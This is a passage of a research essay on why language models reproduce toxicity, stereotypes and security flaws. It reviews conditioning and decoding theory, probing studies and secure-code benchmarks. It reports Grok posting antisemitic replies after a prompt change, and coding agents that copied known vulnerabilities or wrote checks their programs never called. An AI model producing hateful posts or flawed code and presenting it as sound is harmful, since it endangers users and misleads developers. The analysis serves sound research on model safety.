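The same mechanism can make text less toxic. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The model was trained to predict the text but not the domain. They left the domain out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

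The researchers then sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens with no prompt, and repeated this with en.wikipedia.org as the prompt. Adding the prompt lowered average toxicity, measured by the open classifier Detoxify, for both this model and one trained in the ordinary way. The drop was larger for the model trained with tags, and the paper describes the reduction as several-fold. Each model's weights and vocabulary were the same in both conditions.

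In the example with two kinds of source, a tag like this changes the first column. If it reduces the chance of a rough source from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that the first word is hostile falls from 2.0% to 0.65%. After one hostile word, the next is hostile 7% of the time with the tag and 23% without it. After two, the tag makes little difference, and the figures are 28% and 30%.

CTRL's results fit this pattern. With no prompt, its output was clearly less toxic with the Wikipedia label than with the web label. After toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.82 with the Wikipedia label and 0.85 with the web label. Gao and colleagues tested toxicity only without a prompt, so their result does not show that a tag would protect a model from a hostile user.

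The tag can affect accuracy as well as toxicity. The model trained with tags answered 53.6% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with boards.4chan.org in front of them, and 60.9% with the trivia site factmonster.com there instead.

### Stereotypes change with the setting

Social bias also depends on the surrounding text, including text that seems irrelevant. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as one about a mechanic who tells a customer that the repair is complete. With the sentence alone, the choices tended to follow gender stereotypes about the role. When the researchers added an earlier sentence that used a pronoun for the other person, in this case the customer, the correlation with stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the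 best predictor of the mechanic's. An earlier gendered word can therefore influence later pronouns by displacing a stereotype instead of strengthening it.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, varied the setting more systematically. They used items from StereoSet, each of which offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option, and asked models to pick the one that "most people would consider typical". A short premise before each item set the country, the year, the style of conversation and whether the observer was similar to the person described. They tested six models on 50 items, with 360 versions of each item to cover every combination of 12 countries, 5 years, 3 styles and 2 observers.

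The models chose the stereotype in 70% to 80% of cases overall. The table shows how many percentage points each change added at temperature 0. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Dissimilar instead of similar observer | 1990 instead of 2030 | Gossip instead of direct statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 13.3* | 6.4* | 3.1* |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.7* | 2.6 | 1.0 |
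| Qwen3-235B | 3.2* | 4.9* | 4.8* |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 3.0 | 9.1* | 7.0* |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.0* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 5.1* | 4.1* |

The rate also varied with place, and for DeepSeek it ranged from 60.0% to 76.3% across combinations of country and year. Some effects depended on the model. In a larger test with 4,229 items, gossip made Llama and Mistral models choose the stereotype less often.

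The question asks what people find typical, so a stereotyped answer can be a correct report of other people's views. People may well have held more stereotypes in 1990 than they will in 2030, and a model that gives more stereotyped answers for 1990 is not necessarily more prejudiced. The observer's effect is harder to explain this way. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes, and claim only that a bias score from one fixed prompt may not hold in another setting.

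### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler in replies to users. On July 12, xAI said on X that a software update had added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt for about 16 hours, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The company tested the instructions and attributed the posts to those directing Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce what users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

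If this account is accurate, the same model behaved differently because its context had changed, which explains why the posts began and ended when they did. A change in the training data could not have had that effect within hours. But Grok could write such posts only because training had already given them some probability, which the prompt raised.

The case is also weaker evidence for simple continuation than it first appears, because Grok is an assistant and was instructed to match the tone of the thread. It may have been following that instruction as well as continuing a pattern. To separate the two, someone would have to run the same threads with and without the instruction. xAI described such tests in its statement but gave no figures from them, and the company has an interest in blaming a few lines of text that it can delete.

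## Why token probabilities do not represent whether a text is safe

Putting en.wikipedia.org before a text made the model's output less toxic because the model then predicted what usually follows that tag. The tag is only a proxy for the property developers want, such as being non-toxic or, for code, having no security flaws. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given a chosen property is proportional to the probability of the text multiplied by the probability that the text has the property. Ordinary decoding uses only the first of these two factors.

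### The missing factor

Let a be a property of the finished text, such as "no user input reaches the database unchecked". To write text with this property, software should draw each token xᵢ from P(xᵢ | earlier tokens, a). Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, a method for controlling generated text, use Bayes' rule to split this probability into two factors:

P(xᵢ | earlier tokens, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | earlier tokens) × P(a | x₁, …, xᵢ)

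The ∝ means the software multiplies the two factors for each candidate token, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The first factor is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the property if the model writes xᵢ now and then continues as usual. Plain sampling, temperature, truncation and beam search use only the first factor.

Using both factors at every step gives exactly the right distribution. The rescaling divides by P(a | earlier tokens), so when the chain rule multiplies the steps together, each second factor cancels against the divisor of the next step. For a whole text X, this leaves

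P(X | a) = P(X) × P(a | X) / P(a)

If the finished text determines whether it has the property, P(a | X) is either 1 or 0. Conditioning on a then gives unsafe texts zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the safe ones.

### A database query

Suppose a model is writing a program that looks up a customer in a database, and it can begin the query in two ways. One inserts the user's input directly into the database command, so a malicious user can add commands of their own. The other puts a placeholder in the command and passes the input separately, so the database treats the input only as data.

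In an invented example, pasting has a probability of 0.7 and leads to a secure program 10% of the time, because later code occasionally checks the input before running the query. The placeholder has a probability of 0.3 and leads to a secure program 95% of the time. Plain sampling then gives a secure program in 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 35.5% of cases. Multiplying each opening's probability by its chance of leading to a secure program gives weights of 0.07 and 0.285, which rescale to about 20% for pasting and 80% for the placeholder.

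The table shows the share of secure programs when a rule applies to this first choice and the rest of the program comes from plain sampling. In the last column, the probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.3, but the more likely opening is now the one that leads to secure code 95% of the time.

| Rule for the first choice | Likelier opening is risky | Likelier opening is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 35.5% | 69.5% |
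| Temperature 0.5 | 23% | 82% |
| Greedy | 10% | 95% |
| Weighted by the second factor | 78% | 91% |

Lowering the temperature makes results worse in one column and better in the other. A rule that receives only the numbers 0.7 and 0.3 must treat both cases alike. In this sense, token probabilities do not represent safety. Even the last row falls short of 100%, because a program can still become insecure after a good opening. Removing every insecure program would require applying the same weighting at every later token.

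### Adding up every possible ending

The second factor is hard to compute because it is a sum over every continuation the model might write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to generate, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that should end in the word "love". It is easy to check whether a finished text does, but computing the probability in advance requires adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that end that way.

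Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that this sum has no general shortcut. Their proof uses a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and an artificial model that writes m random bits, one for each variable. The text ends there if those values make the formula true, and otherwise the model adds one more symbol before ending. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, since it is quick to check whether given values make the formula true. But the probability that the text ends right after the m bits is the share of all 2ᵐ combinations that make the formula true. Computing it exactly means counting the formula's solutions, and no efficient method is known for that.

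It is easier to impose a condition on the beginning of a text, such as a prompt, than on its outcome, because the model only has to continue from the prompt. Pachet and Roy add that approximate ways of imposing conditions on the outcome distort the model's distribution, and that this bias is separate from any bias in the training data.

The proof concerns exact values in the worst case, and the values can often be estimated. In the database example, software could have the model finish the program 100 times from each opening and count the secure results. That would usually put each rate within 10 percentage points of the true value, but it takes a lot of computation. Yang and Klein consider the 200 most likely tokens at each step, so sampling 100 continuations of 200 tokens for each would mean generating four million tokens to choose one. They instead train a classifier to estimate the second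 factor from the unfinished text, and they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee the property.

### Banning a word is easier, but has side effects

Some properties can be judged before the text is finished. Yang and Klein call these "prefix-checkable". For example, a banned word breaks the rule as soon as it appears, so a sampler can guarantee its absence by never choosing it. Most security properties can't be judged from unfinished text, because an earlier check may make a dangerous-looking line harmless, and a later line may make a harmless one dangerous.

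Even for a simple ban, blocking a word at each step gives a different result from discarding the texts that contain it, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. Suppose half of a model's texts begin with an opening that leads to the banned word 90% of the time, and the other half with one that leads to it 10% of the time. If software discards every text with the word, 90% of the remaining texts have the second opening. If it blocks the word at each step, half the texts still have the first opening, and the model switches to another word only at the point where it would have produced the banned one. If the banned word is a slur, the likely result is a hostile sentence that lacks only the slur.

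### Can training absorb the second factor?

In some cases, no efficient model can have ordinary probabilities equal to the filtered ones, so a developer cannot always train a new efficient model that makes plain sampling enough.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can produce them easily by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A causal model that writes the large number first must factor it to continue correctly, which cannot be done efficiently under the paper's assumptions.

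In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) consider strings made up of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. Checking whether a finished string is valid takes little computation. But to give the first value after the formula the right probability, a model must determine whether any solution starts with that value, which is an NP-complete problem. Lin and colleagues prove that no autoregressive model can give positive probability to exactly the valid strings if its size and its computation per token grow only polynomially with length, even with more training data. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. For certain other distributions, no algorithm can compute the next-token probabilities.

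Kim and colleagues apply the idea to filtering. They show that, unless P = NP, there are an efficient model and an efficient check for which no efficient autoregressive model can reproduce the distribution of the texts that pass. They also note that fine-tuning cannot make a text impossible, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

These theorems do not rule out safe models. They are about matching a filtered distribution exactly, which a model need not do to be safe. For example, a model that gives every user the same harmless sentence is safe, though useless. The theorems' examples are also puzzles designed to be hard, and I know of no proof that toxicity or common security flaws are hard in this way.

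Lin and colleagues also show that hidden text can lift the restriction, because a model could privately write the two primes before it writes the visible document. But if a user supplies the large number in the prompt, any hidden reasoning comes after it, and the model still has to factor the number.

### The text alone may not settle whether it is safe

So far, a has stood for a property that a reader could judge from the finished text alone, but safety often depends on the circumstances too. A slur in a court report has different effects from the same slur sent to a stranger, and code that is harmless on a private laptop can be dangerous on a public server.

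Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example from SVEN, a code model tuned for security. It wrote a function that takes a login token from a web request and unpacks it with Python's pickle format. Unpacking pickle data can run commands hidden inside it, so anyone who could send a request could run code on the server. The same call would be harmless in a script that only reads files it saved itself. CodeQL, a widely used program for finding security flaws, reported no problem because it failed to track the untrusted data inside an error-handling block. The analyser Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the function. To estimate the second factor for this code, a developer would first have to decide which result to trust.

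### Rice's theorem

No perfect analyser can exist to remove such disagreements. By Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

No algorithm can always decide correctly whether a program will ever send unchecked input to the database. Suppose a checker could. For any program Q that does not touch the database, we could build a new program that runs Q and then sends unchecked input. The new program is insecure exactly when Q eventually stops, so the checker would reveal whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

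The theorem rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly. A checker can still reject every insecure program if it also rejects some secure ones, and a language's rules can still make a certain flaw impossible. The theorem also has little bearing on writing code, because a generator can choose which programs to write. A generator that always uses placeholders for user input avoids the flaw in the example without having to judge arbitrary programs.

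### Typical code and the worst input

Likelihood measures how typical a text is, but security is "a worst-case property", as Tessa and colleagues put it. A program that handles four billion possible inputs correctly and fails on one would pass almost any test with random inputs, but an attacker can search for the input that fails.

Secure and insecure code can also differ by a single character. If a loop over an array uses "<=" where it should use "<", it may read past the end. If a model gives "<" a probability of 0.6 and "<=" a probability of 0.4, and the rest of the code is equally likely in both programs, the flawed program is two thirds as probable as the correct one, but that ratio does not indicate that either is exploitable.

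Small risks add up in a large program. If each function has a 99% chance of being secure, independently of the others, a program with 100 functions has only a 37% chance of containing no security flaws.

A good average can also hide failures on particular prompts. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) made small random edits to programming tasks and tested whether the resulting code worked and was secure. When one edit changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", DeepSeek-Coder 33B left out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder. The temperature was 0, so sampling noise does not explain the change. At most positions in the prompts, only a few of the 18 edits affected the outcome. Some edits improved the code, but overall they did more harm than good.

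### Information inside the model

A serious objection to this argument is that the network computes far more than token probabilities, and its internal activations may contain the information about safety that the decoding rule lacks.

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations on secure and insecure versions of the same code and used the average difference as a direction associated with security. In a password example, tokens from the secure version lined up with this direction and tokens from the insecure version pointed against it. When they added the direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it wrote a database query, the model used placeholders for the user's input, and when they subtracted it, the model pasted the input into the query. They conclude that models are "often aware" of flaws as they write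 them. The experiment shows that the pattern can affect the code, but "aware" is a strong word for a pattern in activations. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) similarly reports that hidden states encode more about vulnerabilities than the output shows.

How much information about code safety researchers find in a model's activations depends on the test. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The best probes told safe from vulnerable Python code with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of flaw. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, had less success when they ran eight models on existing C code, most of it from real security fixes. They reached an AUROC of at most 0.648. AUROC is the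 chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable sample scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so guessing gives 0.5. The tasks differ, since Yan and Yao tested one type of flaw at a time in code the model had written itself.

Melo and colleagues did much better when they compared two versions of the same code, before and after a security fix. The vulnerable version lay further along the security-related direction in 87% to 88% of pairs. Unrelated programs differ in so many ways that their scores overlap, but comparing two versions of the same code removes most of those differences.

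This could be useful for decoding, because after rescaling, only the ratios between candidates' second factors matter. Two possible next tokens share the same earlier text, much as the two versions of a program share most of their code. But weighting the candidates requires knowing how much larger one factor is, as well as which is larger, and the experiment used finished code rather than partial code that could still turn out safe or unsafe.

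Sternfeld and colleagues come closer to measuring the second factor. Their probes used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the code would both work and be secure. The average AUROC was about 0.70, and it was higher for flaws that call for an extra check on input, such as SQL injection (0.78), than for those that depend on one local choice, such as a weak encryption setting. A plausible explanation is that the model determines the code's overall structure early and the details in later tokens. However, each probe only had to separate slightly altered versions of a single task, and its predictions did not distinguish broken code from insecure code.

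A model can also contain information about security that doesn't affect its output. Yan and Yao switched off individual attention heads, the network components that combine information from different tokens, and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. A head's effect had almost no correlation with how well a probe could read security from it (at most 0.072 in absolute value). Changing the heads that did have an effect, together with others that affect correctness, reduced the share of programs with unsafe unpacking from 64.7% to zero. Yan and Yao checked the programs with CodeQL, which missed this type of flaw in SVEN's function, so zero means no flaws that CodeQL could detect.

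A model can represent a flaw internally and still write it. Careless code tends to be followed by more careless code, just as one insult makes another more likely, so representing the flaw helps the model predict what comes next. Training rewards accurate prediction whether or not the code is safe. The decoding rule then receives only the final logits, so internal information about security affects the choice of token only as far as it affects those logits.

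Training and prompts can make safe text more likely. If later training changed the probabilities of the insecure and secure database openings from 70/30 to 20/80, plain sampling would produce secure programs 78% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 for that choice, which made secure programs less likely before, would now raise the figure to about 90%. The improvement would come from the model, since the decoding rule would still treat a likely token the same way whether it was safe or dangerous.

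### Can decoding be safe?

Tessa and colleagues write that "token-level decoding cannot verify semantic properties". This is true of rules that use only token probabilities, but such rules can still affect safety. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) found that SVEN's code was both correct and secure 29.1% of the time with top-p sampling and 36.3% of the time with another ordinary decoding rule. Likely code and good code evidently overlapped in these tasks, so the second rule improved the result without checking security. On other tasks, it could just as well favour insecure code.

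The claim also does not apply to decoding that uses further information. The simplest method is to generate a complete text, check it, and start again if it fails. Kim and colleagues note that this reproduces the filtered distribution exactly, provided the drafts come from the original model. In the database example, getting a program that passes a perfect check would take 2.8 drafts on average. With a real analyser, some insecure programs would also pass.

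## Insecure code as a measured case

Code is the clearest test of whether a model passes on the flaws in its training text. Researchers measure toxicity by a classifier's score, but anyone can test a program's security by attacking it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, also gives types of flaw standard names, so studies made years apart can look for the same ones.

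Researchers check code security by testing, static analysis or proof. An exploit test runs the program with hostile input, which shows whether that attack works but not whether a different one would. Static analysis searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it. This takes little effort but is error-prone; CodeQL, for example, missed the unsafe login function. For a proof, software expresses the question of whether any input can break the program as a logical formula, and a solver searches for such an input.

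### Copilot's early record

In 2021, the paper that introduced Codex, the OpenAI model behind the original GitHub Copilot, warned that such models can learn "bad habits" from their training data. That year, Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot on tasks chosen because they invite high-risk flaws, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Because of how the tasks were chosen, 40% is not the share of all Copilot code that was insecure. Kadam (2026) cites the figure in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies.

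Kadam also describes a study by Asare and colleagues that tested Copilot in situations where human developers had written vulnerable C or C++ code. Copilot produced the flaw more often than the eventual fix, but less consistently than the developers had. Because the study included only cases where the developers had made the mistake, almost any other programmer would look good by comparison. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Copilot reproduces flaws without amplifying them.

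### Comparing flawed code with its fix

Copilot's output depends on both the model's probabilities and the decoding rule that picks tokens from them. In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues measured the probabilities directly. They took public fixes for 2,422 known vulnerabilities and paired the code before each fix with the code after it, including a few unchanged lines around the change. Some vulnerabilities appear more than once, so there are 2,516 pairs, in 25 CWE categories. They then measured the probability that each of six base models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, assigned to each version. The models were two sizes of CodeLlama, two of StarCoder2, DeepSeek-Coder and Mellum.

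The paper's main result is a bias toward insecure code in about 92% of cases. Its main example is code from NumPy, a library for numerical computing, that processes a nested array and checks that the array does not have too many dimensions. The vulnerable version processes the array before checking it, so an array with too many dimensions can overflow a buffer. The fix moves the check before the processing. DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable version a total log-probability of −300.22 and the fixed version −305.13. The difference of 4.91 makes the vulnerable version about 136 times as likely (e^4.91 ≈ 136).

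Both versions are about 187 tokens long (each total divided by the average loss per token), so length does not explain this gap. But a factor of 136 over that many tokens is only 2.6% per token, which a slight tendency to order code one way could produce. The vulnerable order was also public first, so the model may have been trained on more copies of it.

The factor also doesn't mean that the model would write the flaw 136 times as often. Each exact text has a probability of 10⁻¹³⁰ or less, and the same function can be written in countless other ways, both secure and insecure.

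### What the 92% counts

Melo and colleagues compared the two versions on three measures. The ranges cover the six models.

| Measure | Pairs in which the fixed version does better |
|---|---|
| Total log-probability of the text | 15–16% |
| Perplexity, based on the average loss per token | 73–76% |
| Entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token | 72–76% |
| All three | 8–9% |

A pair counts towards the 92% if the vulnerable version does better on at least one of the three measures. If the measures were independent coin tosses, 87.5% of pairs would qualify by chance. Perplexity and entropy are correlated, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the rate expected from a model with no preference is clearly well above 50%. The paper acknowledges that its definition is inclusive and that total log-probability drives the result. In about 60% of pairs, the fixed version did better on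 perplexity and entropy but worse on total log-probability.

Shorter texts tend to have a higher total log-probability, because each additional token adds a negative number to the sum. The fixed versions are longer by 71 to 136 tokens on average, depending on how each model splits code into tokens. In the NumPy example, a token lowers the total by about 1.6. At that rate, 71 extra tokens lower it by 114, which makes the text about 10⁴⁹ times less likely. A long, harmless comment would have a similar effect, so the figure of roughly 85% for total log-probability is weak evidence about security.

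Melo and colleagues tested whether length was the cause and concluded that it was not. For CodeLlama-7B, the correlation between the difference in length and the outcome was only −0.078, and the effect in a regression was not significant (p = 0.595). But the test only measures whether a larger difference in length matters more than a smaller one. If a few extra tokens are usually enough to decide the outcome, the correlation will be weak even when length is the whole explanation. The two statistics are also hard to reconcile, since a correlation of that size over 2,500 pairs would normally be highly significant. A better control would compare security fixes with other edits that add the same number of tokens.

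The paper keeps the total on the grounds that greedy decoding would write the version with the higher total. But greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, as in the earlier example with two pronouns. The first token where the two versions differ affects which version it writes more than the total does.

Larger models had a smaller average gap in total log-probability, which Melo and colleagues interpreted as better alignment with secure code. But larger models also tend to predict every token better, so the same extra lines lower their total less. The share of pairs in which the fixed version had the higher total hardly changed with size, rising from 15.5% to 16.1% between the two StarCoder2 models and from 16.0% to 16.3% between the two CodeLlama models.

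By contrast, perplexity, which averages over tokens, is lower for the fixed code in about three quarters of pairs. Older research cited in the paper also found buggy code less predictable than its correction. But perplexity is also an imperfect measure, because a routine check such as "if the size is too large, return an error" is easy to predict and lowers the average loss. The study therefore doesn't establish whether base models favour insecure or secure code. To measure how often a model writes insecure programs, researchers have to generate programs with it and test them.

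### Removing insecure code from the training data

For toxicity, the best evidence on causes came from filtering the training text. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) applied the same method to code. They ran the analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from public repositories, and it flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%. They then fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, a small code model, on all the functions and another on only those that Bandit had not flagged.

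The two copies received five short task descriptions. For the three on encryption, shell commands and evaluating an expression, both wrote broken code, such as the same check repeated dozens of times. For a task about reading data from a file, both wrote the same safe code. Only the database task showed a difference between them. The copy trained on everything pasted the username into the query, while the copy trained on filtered code used a placeholder, although its query also needed repair.

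The difference is in the expected direction, but it rests on one prompt. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence "weak but supporting". Both copies also started from a CodeT5 model already trained on unfiltered code, so the experiment could not show what a model would write if it had never been trained on insecure code.

Comparing the 6% figure with the 40% of Copilot's programs that were vulnerable does not show amplification, because the two percentages have different baselines. Most functions do nothing that affects security. If one function in ten does, and 60% of those contain a flaw, then 6% of all functions are flawed. The right baseline for Copilot would be how often people write vulnerable code when they do the same tasks.

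### Showing a model vulnerable code

If models reproduce insecure code from a prompt the way they reproduce insults, a vulnerable example should make their own code less secure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoK*, a review of AI coding tools that includes new experiments. They took 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions with available fixes. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote new code after seeing either the vulnerable or the fixed version.

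Vulnerable examples raised the rate of flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant for any model. Telling the models to imitate the example closely made no clear difference. The baseline rate was about 45%, so the models often wrote insecure code without copying it from the prompt. The review also concludes that fixed examples do not help. This conclusion comes from the same comparison, because every prompt contained either a vulnerable example or its fixed version.

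The result may be less firm than it looks. On average, each model produced 48 flaws only after the vulnerable examples and 31 only after the fixed ones, numbers the review treats as symmetrical. Its statistical test also treated the two sets of outputs as unrelated, although each vulnerable function had a matching fix. A paired test is more sensitive and might have found a small effect. The models were also assistants, whose later training may have weakened any tendency to continue a pattern, so a base model could behave differently.

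Another experiment in the review suggests that fine-tuning can make insecure code more common even when the new training data contains none. Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two assistants on online comments, then had them write Python. Relative to the original models, flaws rose by 16% after fine-tuning on harmless comments and by 34% after fine-tuning on toxic ones. The count came partly from Pylint, a general code checker, so it may include ordinary programming mistakes as well as security flaws.

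### A solver that looks for an attack

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used formal methods to check code written by seven assistants, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each assistant wrote one program for each of 500 security-sensitive prompts at temperature 0. The checker flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, and in 1,055 cases the Z3 solver produced a specific input that triggers the flaw. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the checker, so they have an interest in showing that it finds flaws others miss.

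A typical case is a line of C that reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. The solver treats n as any 32-bit number, searches for a value at which the computed 4n is smaller than n, and finds n = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times this number is 2³² + 4, but a 32-bit calculation drops the 2³², leaving 4. The program therefore reserves four bytes, enough for one integer, and may then write more than a billion integers.

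Such a proof depends on assumptions about the machine and the attacker. On a 64-bit machine, C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, where the same n causes no overflow. The proof also depends on an attacker being able to choose n. However, Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven selected flaws, and six worked.

The average depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The checker flagged 87% of programs that do integer arithmetic, 67% of those that allocate memory, 56% of those that handle input, 44% of those that deal with authentication and 25% of those that use cryptography. Without the first two categories, the average would fall from 55.8% to about 42%.

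In a smaller test with 50 prompts and five older models, instructions to follow good security practice reduced the share of flagged programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, or by ten programs out of 250. The rate fell by 12 points for Mistral Large but rose by two for Llama 3.3 70B. Memory flaws barely changed. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models learned to leave out the overflow check because C code on the internet usually does, but they did not examine any training data.

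They also gave 89 of the proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%). The test contained only vulnerable programs, so a model that flagged every program as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that models contain more knowledge about security than their code shows. Their paper, also called *SoK*, reviews methods for generating secure code and includes a test with 6,382 questions about secure coding rules. All four systems tested averaged at least 86% on every set of rules. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote correct and secure code for only 41% of 119 short programming tasks. Across ten models, those that scored higher on the questions tended to write more code that was correct and secure.

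### Coding agents in late 2026

The newest tests use agents, which are models that can read files, run programs and revise their work over many steps. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they removed the affected function, files or a whole section of the project, which gave 450 tasks. An agent must write the missing code from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it withstands attack.

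Six frontier agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure most often, in 25.1% of tasks, and the other five did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. In 252 tasks, none of the six wrote code that was both working and secure.

These tasks are harder than everyday programming. In every one, a human developer had already introduced a serious flaw, and for most of them the researchers favoured vulnerabilities that needed large fixes in large projects. So the result does not mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is unsafe. Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, but the team's model ranked in the middle of the group.

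In one Java task, agents had to import settings from an uploaded archive in YAML, a common text format. Kimi-K3 used the library's default loader, which can create an object of any Java class named in the file. Kimi-K3 also wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four attack tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the functional and attack tests.

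Security experts examined 20 failed attempts from each agent. GPT-5.6-Sol often rewrote the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 copied code word for word more often than the other five agents. This is the most direct evidence that flaws pass from training text to output, because the agents were restoring specific pieces of public code. Kimi-K3 instead left out any defence that the description did not spell out, and GLM-5.3 wrote checks that its program never called.

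Agents did better with flaws that careful coding prevents anyway. The table pools all six.

| Type of weakness | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% |
| File paths | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or queries | 23.9% |
| Unsafe unpacking of data | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 14.6% |
| Requests to addresses an attacker chooses | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

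A bounds check is part of writing an array function well. But an ordinary description doesn't specify which data a response must not reveal. To avoid the flaws at the bottom of the table, an agent would have to consider how people will use and attack the finished program.

Every agent produced working and secure solutions at least as often when it rebuilt a section of the project, which meant writing more code, as when it filled in one function. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap leads the agent to repeat the original flaw. If so, surrounding code may influence the agent in a way that the separate examples in the earlier experiment did not.

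### Asking for secure code

When each task included a one-sentence request for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", three of four agents improved much more than the results of *Broken by Default* would suggest. The table shows these results beside those of the other two experiments. For *Broken by Default*, it gives the share of programs that the checker did not flag, and for the others, the share that worked and were secure.

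| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | With a security instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Broken by Default* | Average of five older models | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| Short tasks (Patir and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| Short tasks (Patir and colleagues) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
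| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |

In each of the last two tests, the weakest model gained least. This makes sense because an instruction can only bring out defences that a model is able to write. The gains of the three agents that improved also show that many of their insecure programs did not come from a lack of ability. Even with the reminder, more than half the tasks still failed, and exposure of private information hardly improved.

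### Do stronger models write safer code by default?

Kadam tested thirteen current models in October 2026. One of the tests was BaxBench, which has 392 tasks in which a model builds the server side of a web application and the result is then attacked. Three closed models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, produced applications that both worked and were secure in 56% to 59% of tasks. The leading open-weight models did so in 40% to 52%, and three weaker open models in 26% to 33%. Across all thirteen models, BaxBench scores correlated at 0.97 with success at contest programming.

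Part of that correlation is automatic. BaxBench gives no credit to an application that fails its functional tests, so a model that writes working code more often scores higher even if that code is no safer. A fairer measure is the share of working programs that are secure. For the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, dividing the joint rate by the functional rate gives this share. It is between 24% and 25% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although DeepSeek's code worked much less often. DeepSeek's lower joint score comes entirely from programs that did not work. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the share is 28%.

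Other evidence supports the trend even after this correction. In Patir and colleagues' tests on BaxBench, attacks failed against 65% of the working applications from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and 30% of those from the weaker Qwen2.5-14B. Kadam also counted the security problems that analysers found per thousand lines of code, which can be measured whether or not the program works. This count had a correlation of −0.97 with contest success. When BaxBench was new, about half of each model's working programs withstood the attacks. The closed models' joint scores imply that at least 56% of their working programs now do, a modest improvement.

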